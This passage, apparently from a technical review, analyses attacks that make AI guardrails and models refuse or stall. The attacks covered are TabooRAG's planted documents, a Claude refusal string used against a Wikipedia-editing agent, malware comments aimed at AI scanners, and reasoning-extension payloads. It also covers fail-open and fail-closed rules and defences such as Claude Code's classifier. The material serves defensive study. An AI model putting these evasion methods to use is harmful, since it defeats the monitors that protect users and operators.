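Li and colleagues compared TabooRAG with five other attacks on nine models, using three sets of 200 questions. They ran each attack with and without Meta's Prompt Guard, a filter that screened new documents for prompt injection before they entered the collection. The figures are success rates averaged over all 27 combinations of model and question set.

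| Attack | What the attacker plants for each question | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | One document that makes the subject look restricted | 66.2% | 62.1% |
| WDoS | A safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 50.1% | 3.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | Five documents supporting a refusal | 41.8% | 25.2% |
| AuthChain, adapted | One document with invented evidence and authority | 41.0% | 35.2% |
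| Jamming Attack | Text found by trial and error on the target | 30.4% | 7.2% |
| MutedRAG | A command to discuss something dangerous | 18.0% | 5.7% |

Li and colleagues' main comparison uses the best rival in each combination, which is a harder test than beating any one rival. With the filter, the rivals average 37.1%, against 62.1% for TabooRAG. Li and colleagues had to adapt PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, which were designed to make systems give wrong answers, so better adaptations may exist.

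Three of these attacks, Jamming Attack, MutedRAG and WDoS, came from earlier research on making such systems refuse. They planted odd-looking text or undisguised instructions, and the filter removed most of this material. Without the filter, WDoS was more successful than TabooRAG on one set of questions, with success rates up to 99%, but with the filter on, its rates there never exceeded 7.2%. TabooRAG lost only about four percentage points because its documents contain nothing that an injection filter would detect.

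TabooRAG works even when the right answer is available. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 every document known to contain the answer, along with the material it already received, and TabooRAG still succeeded on 77.8% of the questions, slightly more than before. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, so it had depended on keeping the right documents out. In most of TabooRAG's failures against GPT-5.2, the search never returned the planted document. When it did, the model failed to answer 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the set of questions.

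GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as ordinary and the other 92 as harmless but close to a risky topic, such as medicine. An attacker therefore doesn't need a question that already sounds suspicious.

The success rates depend on what counts as a refusal. The systems were told to say "I don't know" when the documents held no answer, and Li and colleagues counted that reply as a successful attack if the model had answered the question before. Such a reply could reflect confusion rather than a judgement that the topic was forbidden. When they removed the instruction and asked again in 212 of these cases, 206 became open refusals. People also reviewed 17,300 of GPT-5.2's judgements about what was a refusal and disagreed with fewer than 1%, so GPT-5.2's standards probably did not distort the results much.

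Unlike Zhang and colleagues' strings, each TabooRAG document targets one question, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask. This makes TabooRAG better suited to suppressing answers about a particular product or person than to stopping a coding agent, since the attacker doesn't know the user's task.

### Alignment homogeneity

Documents prepared on one model also worked on the others, even though the nine models came from six developers. Li and colleagues tested every pairing of a surrogate and a target on one set of questions, and success rates ranged from 42.3% to 90.7%. They attribute this to alignment homogeneity, meaning that developers train their models separately but teach them to refuse broadly the same things, such as physical harm, discrimination and legal trouble. A document that makes a subject seem to belong to one of these categories should therefore work on most models.

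If this is right, the same documents should tend to block many models at once. Li and colleagues tested this by counting, for each document, the number C of models it blocked. If each model's result were independent of the others', the variance of C would be the sum of the separate variances, so this ratio would be about 1:

Variance of C / Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ)

where pₘ is the success rate on model m. The observed ratio was 3.2. Suppose that all nine models had a success rate of 66%, close to the average. Independent results would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 models, and a ratio of 3.2 raises it to about 2.6. Some documents block nearly every model and others almost none.

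A shared search engine could produce part of this effect, because a document that the search misses fails on all nine models. Li and colleagues therefore ran another analysis on documents that the search had returned. After they removed the differences in the models' average success rates, a single common pattern accounted for 36.6% of the remaining variation. In simulations with independent models, that figure was almost always below about 15%. The results on models from other developers also predicted whether a document would block a given model. Given one document that had blocked the model and one that had not, the prediction ranked them correctly about 80% of the time.

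These tests show that the models share a weakness, but similar safety training is only one possible reason. Some documents may be convincing enough to mislead any capable reader. Li and colleagues have some evidence that refusal training is involved. In five open models, they identified a direction in the internal activity that separates refused requests from answered ones, and TabooRAG's documents shifted the activity in that direction. The older attacks shifted it much less in the newer models. Comparing these models with versions that had no safety training would be more decisive.

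The attack exploits the answering model's safety training rather than a separate guardrail. The only guardrail in the main tests was the injection filter, which failed to block the documents. Li and colleagues did not test the documents on a guardrail that checks an agent's actions. Such a guardrail might react as the answering models did, since its developers probably gave it similar categories of harm. Or it might treat a false legal notice as irrelevant to whether a command is safe to run, much as Zhou and colleagues' guardrail ignored puzzles.

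### A test string that stopped Claude

The best-documented refusal-inducing text outside a laboratory was a test string that Anthropic published for software developers. Claude can stop partway through a reply when a separate classifier detects a problem, and applications have to handle the incomplete text. The string always caused this refusal, so developers could test their applications without writing a harmful request. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could get the string into Claude's input could trigger the refusal too. The string worked in documents, tool results and shared conversations, and it affected the coding agent Claude Code as well as applications built on Claude.

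One copy of the string could block a whole conversation. Many applications resend the earlier messages with each new one, so Claude kept refusing until somebody removed the string or started a new conversation. A planted README also stays in an agent's history, but the string triggered a refusal immediately and every time.

*The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, describes how an editor used the string against an AI agent that edited Wikipedia. The editor placed it on the agent's talk page, a public page for messages to an account, with a remark about testing Claude's kill switch. The agent fetched the page on every scheduled run, and each time its session ended without an error message. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which made it look as if the agent had done something wrong, so its operators first removed its Wikipedia work. The failures continued, probably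 because the string was still in the agent's saved history. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

clawtom is itself the agent in question, built on Claude, so this is one account by an AI system of its own failure. The technical details match Frichette's description. The episode shows how little the attacker needed, since anyone can edit a Wikipedia talk page and the string was in public documentation. It also shows how hard a refusal can be to diagnose when the software reports it as misconduct or doesn't report it at all.

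Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026, according to Frichette. The fix was possible because the attack depended on one exact string that the company controlled. No vendor can block TabooRAG's documents this way, because they have no fixed wording and work by describing dangers that the model is supposed to guard against.

### Refusal text in malware

In June 2026, security companies reported malware that carried text meant to stop AI scanners from examining it. Developers often install packages from public collections such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Many teams now have a language model examine a suspicious package before they trust it. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a campaign that had affected 471 package releases across the two collections and stole passwords, access keys and other credentials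 from developers' computers.

In the version that Socket analysed, the malicious file began with a long comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs a program but a language model reads. The comment contained fake instructions and material likely to break a model's safety rules. According to Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, the material was about nuclear and biological weapons.

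Unlike in the other cases, the file was dangerous, but the request to analyse it was harmless, and the attacker wanted the safeguard to reject that request. An older trick is to plant a claim that the file is safe, in the hope that the scanner will repeat it. Refusal text doesn't require a false verdict, because if the scanner gives no verdict and the system around it fails open, the package goes through unexamined, much as the overloaded Snort let the Nimda attacks pass unreported.

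In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), at the security company JFrog, tested one such file on several models through chat applications, an API and a coding agent, and on a model running on a local computer.

| Model and set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, every set-up tested | Refused |
| Gemini, direct programming access | Refused |
| Gemini, chat application | Identified the malware |
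| ChatGPT | Identified the malware |
| DeepSeek | Identified the malware |
| Qwen, running locally | Identified the malware |

The difference between the two Gemini results suggests that the safeguards around a model mattered more than its ability to understand the code. Cohen also watched the blocked replies as they appeared. The models had begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before a separate safety layer cut them off and replaced the analysis with a refusal. A more capable model would not have solved this, because the safety layer discarded the analysis whether or not it was right.

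Nobody has published a success rate for the technique in real use. Cohen tested one file and warns that results will change as companies adjust their safeguards. He reports no run of the same file without the planted text, so his results can't separate the text's effect from the malware's. That comparison matters because models sometimes refuse legitimate security work even when no attacker is trying to provoke them. The 2024 models in Campbell and colleagues' study refused 34.3% of such requests to analyse malware.

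Socket's report is also cautious, stating that the text can cause refusals or confusion in poorly designed scanners that don't separate a file's contents from their own instructions, and that conventional detection methods still work. Socket shows its own AI scanner identifying a package from the same campaign, but that package did not contain the file with the planted text, so the example doesn't show whether the scanner would resist it. The public cases are also only those that researchers caught, so a package that made every scanner refuse, and that nobody then checked by other means, would be missing from these reports.

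## What happens when the verdict comes late or never comes?

A slow check delays the action it is evaluating and, if several agents share the guardrail, every check waiting behind it. The operator can shorten the wait by cutting off checks that run too long, but the software must then handle actions that have no verdict.

### How one slow check delays the rest

A slow job at the front of a queue delays the quick jobs behind it, which engineers call head-of-line blocking. Queueing theory gives the size of the delay for a simple case in which the guardrail runs one check at a time, in order of arrival, and new checks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. If a check takes time S, with average E[S], the guardrail is busy for a fraction ρ = λE[S] of the time.

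A new check has to wait for any check already running. If the running check takes s seconds in total, s/2 seconds remain on average when the new one arrives. Long checks take up more of the guardrail's time, so a new check is more likely to arrive during one. Allowing for this, the average time left on the running check is λE[S²]/2.

The newcomer also has to wait for the checks already in the queue. If W is the average wait, the queue holds λW checks on average, and each takes E[S] seconds, which adds ρW. So W = λE[S²]/2 + ρW, and solving for W gives

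W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Félix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out around 1930.

If a check arrives every two seconds on average (λ = 0.5) and each takes exactly one second, the guardrail is busy half the time and the average wait is 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 seconds.

Now suppose planted text makes 1% of the checks take 100 seconds, which is one slow check every 200 seconds or so. The average check takes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 seconds, and the guardrail is busy 99.5% of the time. The average of S² rises from 1 to 0.99 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 100.99. The average wait becomes

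0.5 × 100.99 / (2 × 0.005) ≈ 5,050 seconds, or about 84 minutes

The other 99% of checks still take only a second to run once they reach the front. The wait is so long because the slow checks have used up nearly all the spare capacity, and small changes in their number make a big difference:

| Share of checks that take 100 seconds | Time the guardrail is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.5 seconds |
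| 0.5% | 75% | 50 seconds |
| 0.9% | 95% | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 99.5% | 84 minutes |
| 1.1% | More work than it can do | Grows without limit |

The 84 minutes is a steady-state average, the wait once the queue has settled. If the queue starts empty, the average wait after the first hour is about five minutes, and it takes weeks to get close to 84. The formula also assumes that checks keep arriving however long the queue gets. But an agent waiting for a verdict doesn't propose further actions, so with four agents, no check ever has more than three ahead of it. The example therefore describes a service with many users better than a small team's own guardrail. If ten guardrails shared one queue and received ten times the traffic, checks would wait roughly a tenth as long.

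Stopping every check after 10 seconds cuts the average wait to about 1.1 seconds. The cap helps this much because the wait depends on the sum of the squared running times, to which a 100-second check adds 10,000 and a 10-second check adds only 100.

The operator gets this benefit only if the cap stops the model itself. If the agent's software stops waiting but the guardrail keeps generating text, the queue stays blocked. Retries also reduce the gain. If the software tries each capped check three times in a row, a slow check takes 30 seconds and the average wait is about 7 seconds. A retry is unlikely to go better than the first attempt, because the planted text is still in the agent's history.

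### Delay in systems with several agents

Zhou and colleagues measured how delay spreads in systems built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting several agents. They put a reasoning guardrail between the agents using NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and the guardrail on Qwen3.5-Flash. The researchers used 25 tasks from five fields and planted text at four points.

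| Where the text entered | Average delay amplification | Highest delay amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a tool call | 10.3 | 106.0 |
| Message between agents | 8.0 | 148.2 |
| Memory shared by the agents | 3.3 | 27.8 |
| The user's instruction | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The peak slowdown of 148 times came from a single check that took 730.8 seconds, which implies a normal time of about five seconds. The most extreme checks generated more than 82,000 tokens and stopped only because they reached the output limit.

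The averages depend heavily on a few extreme cases. The published figures are consistent with each task running once at each entry point, which would make 25 runs per row. For messages between agents, checking took 8.0 times as long on average. Over 25 runs, those multiples would total 200, with the worst run contributing 148 and the other 24 averaging only about 2.2. A typical planted message roughly doubled the checking time, and a rare one made it more than a hundred times as long. These rare cases cause most of the delay in a queue.

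The average increase in tokens also varied by field, at 12.3-fold for healthcare tasks and 1.3-fold for legal ones. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the gap.

Agents in such systems rewrite what they pass on, which makes the attacker's job harder. The rewriting removed much of the planted text, including its security vocabulary, so the researchers had to search for text whose effect would survive it. Sometimes, though, rewriting helped the attack. After one agent reformatted some raw material, the guardrail's analysis of it grew from 135 characters to 20,425.

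The connections between agents determined how far the delay spread. In one layout, one agent collected material and passed it to three specialists, so one planted document set off three long checks. In another, four agents worked in sequence with a check between each pair, and the delays added up. If the guardrail blocked the planted text at any of these checks, the sequence stopped before the agents finished their task.

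In the third layout, a supervising agent gave work to four worker agents, and one guardrail checked them all in turn from a shared queue. One poisoned worker took up more than 12 minutes of the guardrail's time. The system's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other workers waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

The system lost 23.3% of its throughput, so it still did more than three-quarters of its normal work, and the same job took about 30% longer. That slowdown and a two-minute wait are a lot of damage from one piece of text, but the other workers kept going. The measurements therefore don't support the description in the paper's abstract of starving the other agents and "paralyzing the entire system". "Paralysed" is a fair word for the sequence of four agents when a check blocks the planted text, but that stops one chain of work, not everything that shares the guardrail.

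The 12 minutes and the two-minute waits are also hard to reconcile. If the guardrail handles one check at a time, a check that arrives just after a 12-minute one starts should wait almost 12 minutes. The poisoned worker's 12 minutes were probably spread over several checks, with other workers' checks running in between.

### A time limit needs a rule for missing verdicts

A guardrail may reach its time or token limit before it gives a verdict. A system that then allows the action fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

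Builders sometimes decide without noticing whether a missing verdict allows or blocks an action, through the way their software reads the guardrail's response. If the software blocks an action only when it finds a word like "unsafe", a response that stops halfway through the analysis lets the action go ahead, because it doesn't contain the word. If the software looks for "safe" instead, the same unfinished response blocks the action. The software around ShieldAgent, the guardrail for desktop agents, works the second way and treats an action as unsafe if the line with the verdict is missing.

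Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules using WebGuard, the guardrail for browser agents, and their small test shop. The agent attempted ten shopping tasks under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checking time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 5 of 10 | 1.28 seconds | 0 |
| Planted text, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.28 seconds | 5 |
| Planted text, 30-second limit, fail open | 6 of 10 | 22.30 seconds | 17 |
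| Planted text, 30-second limit, fail closed | 3 of 10 | 57.51 seconds | 34 |

With no 30-second limit, the agent waited for verdicts and completed almost as many tasks as on the clean site, though the delays added time and expense. When the software failed closed, it blocked 34 of the 55 actions the agent proposed, and the agent completed three tasks. Failing open kept the agent working, but it lets any harmful action run without review if its check times out.

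Ten tasks are too few to rank the rules by tasks completed. If failing open and failing closed had the same true success rate, a gap of three or more tasks would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference between six tasks under fail open and five on the clean site could arise by chance even more easily. The count of blocked actions is better evidence, because 34 blocks out of 55 is far too many to be chance and the cause is clear.

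The 30-second limit was also generous, at more than 20 times the normal checking time, so even with the limit and fail open, each step took 17 times as long as usual. The 57.51 seconds per step under fail closed is odd, since no check should have lasted more than 30. Perhaps it is the total checking time, including the 34 timeouts, divided by the 21 actions that went through. That would give about the right result if each of the 21 took nine seconds to check.

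The paper's introduction gives a peak delay amplification of 131 for this experiment. That figure covers all the checks in one checkout task, which took 1,310.8 seconds over 15 steps, compared with about 10 seconds normally. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a single ten-second check that takes 21 minutes. The average check in that task took about 87 seconds, 68 times the normal 1.28. The total grew by a larger factor because the agent seems to have taken about twice as many steps as usual. The task also used 168,045 tokens, more than half the total for all ten tasks, so it raises the experiment's average considerably.

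### When failing open makes sense

Security engineers often treat failing closed as the only responsible choice, but the better rule depends on the costs. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful action run and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Let q be the probability that an action is harmful, given that its check returned no verdict. The expected cost of allowing the action is qH, and the expected cost of blocking it is (1 − q)B. Allowing is cheaper when

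qH < (1 − q)B, which means q < B / (H + B)

Suppose a wrongful block wastes $20 of a developer's time and a harmful action costs $10,000 to clean up. Blocking then costs less on average than allowing only if the chance of harm exceeds a threshold of 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. If one unchecked action in a thousand is harmful, allowing an action costs $10 on average and blocking it costs about $20, so the operator should fail open. If the harm would cost $1 million, the threshold drops to 0.002% and the operator should fail closed.

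This calculation is only safe if timeouts have nothing to do with harm, as when a server is overloaded or a network connection drops. An attacker can break that condition. Let h be the share of all actions that are harmful, t₁ the chance that a harmful action's check returns no verdict, and t₀ the same chance for a harmless action. Then

q = h·t₁ / (h·t₁ + (1 − h)·t₀)

If both kinds of action time out 1% of the time, t₁ and t₀ cancel and q equals h, which is 0.1% in the example. If an attacker makes every harmful action time out while harmless ones still time out 1% of the time, q rises to about 9%. On average, allowing an unchecked action would then cost $910 and blocking it would cost $18. The total number of timeouts would barely change, so an operator watching only that total would see nothing unusual.

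An attacker who only wants to cause delay has the opposite effect on q. Their text makes many checks on harmless content time out, so any given timeout is less likely to hide something harmful. An operator who sees a burst of timeouts can't tell which attacker is responsible, and failing open in response would let the first attacker's content through unchecked.

An attack also raises B. A single wrongful block normally does little harm, because the agent tries something else. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, according to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. Anthropic likewise says that a false positive in Claude Code usually means one retry. But when planted text is causing the timeouts, the same guardrail checks the alternative with that text still in the history and probably times out again, so the user may lose the whole task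 instead of a minute.

Both H and B vary from one action to the next. A wrongly allowed search of a product page does almost no harm, while a wrongly allowed payment may be impossible to reverse. Zhou and colleagues argue that any fixed timeout rule lets the attacker win, by causing either an unreviewed action or a denial of service. That is correct when the same rule applies to every action. An operator who fails open on actions that are easy to undo and fails closed on the rest still loses something, but less than under either rule alone.

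### What vendors' products do

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both fail closed on actions. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't run an action if it can't get a usable answer from its classifier, for example because the request timed out or the software couldn't read the reply. The user sees a faint note under the tool call that the check gave no usable answer. A real denial looks different and usually includes the rule the action broke, according to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode.

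In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the main model's requests. If a response comes back without a verdict, Claude Code denies the action, sometimes after a pause to keep the agent from retrying immediately. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn, and an unattended run ends with an error. Older versions denied every such action but never stopped, according to Anthropic, so an unattended agent could have kept proposing actions that had no chance of running.

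Claude Code handles real blocks separately. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user to approve actions. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, and users can't change either limit.

Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate, if blocks are independent, three wrongful blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million checks, and it would take about 5,000 checks to reach twenty in total. A refusal-inducing attack that blocked half of all checks would reach three in a row after 14 checks on average. Ordinary errors would almost never trigger the pause through three blocks in a row, so the pause is a useful warning sign as well as a fallback.

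Text that looks forbidden can also prevent the classifier from reaching a verdict. A separate safety check on Anthropic's servers sometimes refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action and tells the agent that the action has not been judged unsafe. Retrying doesn't help, since the conversation still contains the same material. Anthropic advises the user to start a new conversation or approve actions by hand. These refusals don't count towards the limits of three and 20, so they never lead to a pause. An outsider would find it hard to cause a refusal through a planted file, because Claude Code removes the results of tool calls from the requests it sends to its classifier.

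Claude Code doesn't always fail closed. The main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent, which works on its own and reports back, and the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code fails open and delivers the report with a warning to verify the work before acting on it. The tradeoff favors failing open here because a report does no harm until the main agent acts on it, and most risky actions that follow go through their own check.

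Codex had similar rules in May 2026. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that an action doesn't run if the reviewing agent fails, times out or returns something unreadable. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's current turn.

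A Codex user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the retry goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer is told that the user approved the action but can still refuse it. This protects against a user who approves something dangerous by mistake, but a reviewer misled by planted text can also refuse the action again. To proceed, the user would have to change the approval settings or run the command themselves.

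NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit, so the builder decides what happens when a verdict is late or missing. In Zhou and colleagues' LangGraph set-up, a check that ran out of tokens counted as a pass, even for content that the guardrail would normally block. They chose the guardrail's prompt and model, and other builders may treat an unfinished response differently.

| Product | When there is no verdict | After repeated blocks |
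|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, actions | Blocks the action; with server review, stops after ten responses in a row | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
| Claude Code, subagent reports | Delivers the report with a warning | Does not apply |
| Codex Auto-review | Doesn't run the action | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| NeMo Guardrails, as Zhou and colleagues set it up | Allowed the content | Not tested |

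Content filters for chat applications face a different trade-off. According to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI, its service for using OpenAI's models, runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a set of classifiers, so a verdict can go missing at two points in each request. If the filter wrongly blocks a reply, the user loses one answer. An unfiltered reply usually does no damage unless somebody reads it and acts on it, so H is often lower than for a shell command and failing open is easier to defend. Failing open is harder to defend if the application passes the reply straight to a tool. Anyone who builds an agent on a content filter should test what the service returns when the filter is slow or unavailable, because a rule that suits a chatbot may be dangerous for software that takes actions.

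### Asking a person instead

The obvious solution is to hold the action until a person has reviewed it. Claude Code does this after repeated blocks and when a conversation has become too long for its classifier to read. Whether this helps depends on how carefully people review the actions.

Anthropic's study of permission prompts suggests that people don't review them very carefully. Paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains the decline, but most testers approved the command even before they had much chance to get tired.

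On these numbers, human fallback is much closer to failing open than to failing closed. In the earlier example, a wrongful block costs $20, a harmful action costs $10,000, and one unchecked action in a thousand is harmful. A person who refuses 13.6% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones lowers the expected cost per unchecked action from $10, the cost of allowing it, to about $9.24. Asking a person is therefore better than allowing the action only if the interruption costs less than 76 cents. When the attacker makes every harmful action time out, asking a person costs about $787 per unchecked action, compared with $910 for allowing it and $18 for blocking it.

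The study may underestimate how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in a research environment with nothing of their own at risk, and the dangerous command was hidden among routine prompts that they had learned to approve. A prompt that appears only after the guardrail has failed is rarer and might get more attention. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them and only 3% of its permission prompts, so they don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want something done differently, which takes less expertise than recognising a dangerous command. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default.

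A fallback prompt has a disadvantage that the study didn't test. A person who reviews a real denial can read the guardrail's reason for it, or at least the name of the rule. After a timeout, the guardrail gives no reason, so the person has to judge a command, perhaps a long one, that the guardrail failed to settle in 30 seconds. In a reasoning-extension attack, the command itself is usually harmless, so approving it is usually right. But a user who has approved ten of these in a row may approve the eleventh out of habit.

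People are slow too, and actions waiting for them form another queue. In Trębacz and colleagues' typical case, 720 of every 10,000 actions go to review. If the reviewer stalled and all of these went to one person at ten seconds each, they would take two hours, which is itself a denial of service. In practice, people in that position look for shortcuts. Anthropic reports that before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that skips all permission checks.

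If an unattended Claude Code run reaches the limit on repeated blocks and has no way to ask anyone, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with whatever else it can do. Anthropic originally ended the run in that situation. The newer rule avoids losing a night's work over three wrongful blocks, but someone who planted text in a project file could get the important steps blocked while the agent spends the night on the rest.

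## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Time limits and failure rules take effect only once a guardrail has stalled. Other defences act earlier, either before planted text reaches the guardrail or while the guardrail is processing it. Researchers have tested some of these against denial-of-service attacks, but the best evidence for the others comes from systems that companies built to stop jailbreaks or reduce costs.

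### Filtering text before the guardrail reads it

An injection detector is a small classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain planted instructions. Operators often run one on web pages and files before a larger model reads them. When Zhou and colleagues tested a common open detector, it scored classic injections at 1.0 but their long-reasoning payloads below 0.001. The payloads look like security documentation, while the detector learned to spot attempts to hijack a model. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would probably also flag many harmless files.

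Another kind of filter looks for unnatural text by measuring its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text badly. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Li and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the documents that different attacks plant in searchable collections. Two older attacks, Jamming Attack and MutedRAG, stood out clearly. TabooRAG's false warnings had about the same range of perplexity as clean documents. Zhou and colleagues argue that such filters miss their payloads for the same reason, since both are fluent prose.

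Perplexity filtering should work better on the near-gibberish strings that make Llama Guard reject harmless requests, but a long file can hide them. If eight tokens in a 2,000-token file are far less predictable than the rest, with ln p of −9 instead of −3, the file's perplexity rises only from about 20 to 20.6. In a 100-token passage, the same eight tokens would raise it to about 32. A filter should therefore score short passages separately, although it will then flag more harmless material that language models predict badly, such as code and part numbers.

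Li and colleagues also tested six defences against TabooRAG, with GPT-5.2 answering the questions. The table gives the attack's success rate on three sets of questions.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Run Prompt Guard on every retrieved document | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
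| Drop retrieved documents that seem irrelevant | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Check each refusal a second time | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Check new documents for plausibility | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Run a fake-news classifier on new documents | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The fake-news classifier did best on average, but the attack still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The classifier did almost nothing on MS MARCO, probably because the search-engine questions there lead to planted documents that look less like news. Rewording helped a lot on MS MARCO but hardly at all elsewhere. The plausibility check passed 96.3% of the complete planted documents, though it rejected most of them once the researchers removed the supporting detail.

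Prompt Guard made the attack slightly more successful on two of the three sets. Li and colleagues explain that a filter can remove useful documents but keep the planted one, leaving the model with less evidence against the false warning. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise.

The second check on refusals failed because the planted document gives a believable reason to refuse. A second reviewer who reads the same false court order will probably agree with the first. Adding reviewers therefore helps little unless they have different information, and one way to ensure that is to withhold the document from the added reviewer.

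### Changing the input at random

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. Random perturbation alters parts of the input before the safeguard reads it, to try to disable the attacker's finely tuned string. Resilient optimization adds defensive text that a search has tuned to counteract that string. Without a defence, the attack strings made the safeguards reject more than 96% of harmless requests, and these methods could reduce that to around 40%.

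The methods also made the safeguards much less accurate in ordinary use. On requests with no attack, detection of harmful content fell below 30% and false positives rose above 10%. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, a safeguard with those error rates would miss more than 70 of them and block more than 990 harmless requests. An operator who adopted one of these methods to prevent wrongful blocking would therefore have that problem even without an attacker.

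These tests used short strings that depend on exact wording. Random changes would probably be even less effective against the long-reasoning payloads and TabooRAG's documents, which depend on meaning, because meaning usually survives a few altered characters.

Zhang and colleagues' other advice adds almost no overhead. They recommend ordinary protection against software flaws and phishing, which attackers could use to reach a prompt template. They also suggest that users who see many failed requests manually inspect what the software is sending.

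### Keeping outsiders' text out of the guardrail's input

If planted text never reaches the guardrail, its wording doesn't matter. Anthropic designed the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode largely on this principle. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, inside a template of rules that customers can partly adjust. The software removes the tool results, including the contents of every file and web page the agent has read. It also removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

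Suppose a README tells the agent to copy the project's access keys to an outside server, and the agent tries. The classifier receives the user's request to fix a test and the agent's command to upload the keys. It can block the upload without tracing it to the README, because the user never asked for it.

The classifier has two stages. The first answers with a single token, block or allow, and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input, reasons in writing and gives the final verdict.

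Zhou and colleagues are wrong to group auto mode with OpenHands, because Anthropic's classifier runs on its own model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company described the design. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, which was possible because the classifier's model is a separate setting. Zhou and colleagues cite the 2025 announcement of Claude Code, which predates auto mode. In OpenHands, the model that rates the risk reads the poisoned README, but Claude Code's classifier doesn't, so their OpenHands measurements are weak evidence about Claude Code.

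This design blocks the direct route for both kinds of denial of service. If the classifier never receives a README, the file can't lengthen its analysis or trigger a false alarm with a fake legal notice. Planted text can still reach the classifier indirectly if the agent copies it into a command, or into a script that it then runs, because the classifier examines the full content of both. A user might also paste a poisoned document into a message. Both routes are harder for an attacker to exploit, because they rely on the agent or the user to reproduce the text.

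The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got a detail. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that acts on "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that job. The agent may have found the name in a legitimate query or made it up, and the classifier receives the same command either way. It also can't check whether the project's instructions call for a particular package.

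Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs on its collection of real cases in which the agent overstepped. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. This suggests that hiding tool results does little harm to accuracy, but the collection has only 52 cases, and none was chosen to test whether a file's contents would have revealed a danger.

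Later changes suggest the classifier had lacked context. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier clearer rules on handling data and more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

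Facts like these come from the software, so they restore some context without letting outsiders write paragraphs for the classifier to read. An outsider may still have chosen some of the names in a list of changed files, but a file name gives an attacker much less room than a README.

The agent itself still reads everything, so Anthropic runs a separate probe over tool results. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context. The probe doesn't block anything, so its mistakes do the user little harm. In an outside test of 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times, none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode switched off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop.

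### Making each check cheap

Reasoning-extension attacks have little effect on guardrails that keep their output very short, such as ShieldAgent, which is trained to stop after a short analysis, and Llama Guard, which answers in three tokens. Short outputs reduce accuracy in difficult cases, and Anthropic's figures for its two stages show roughly by how much.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
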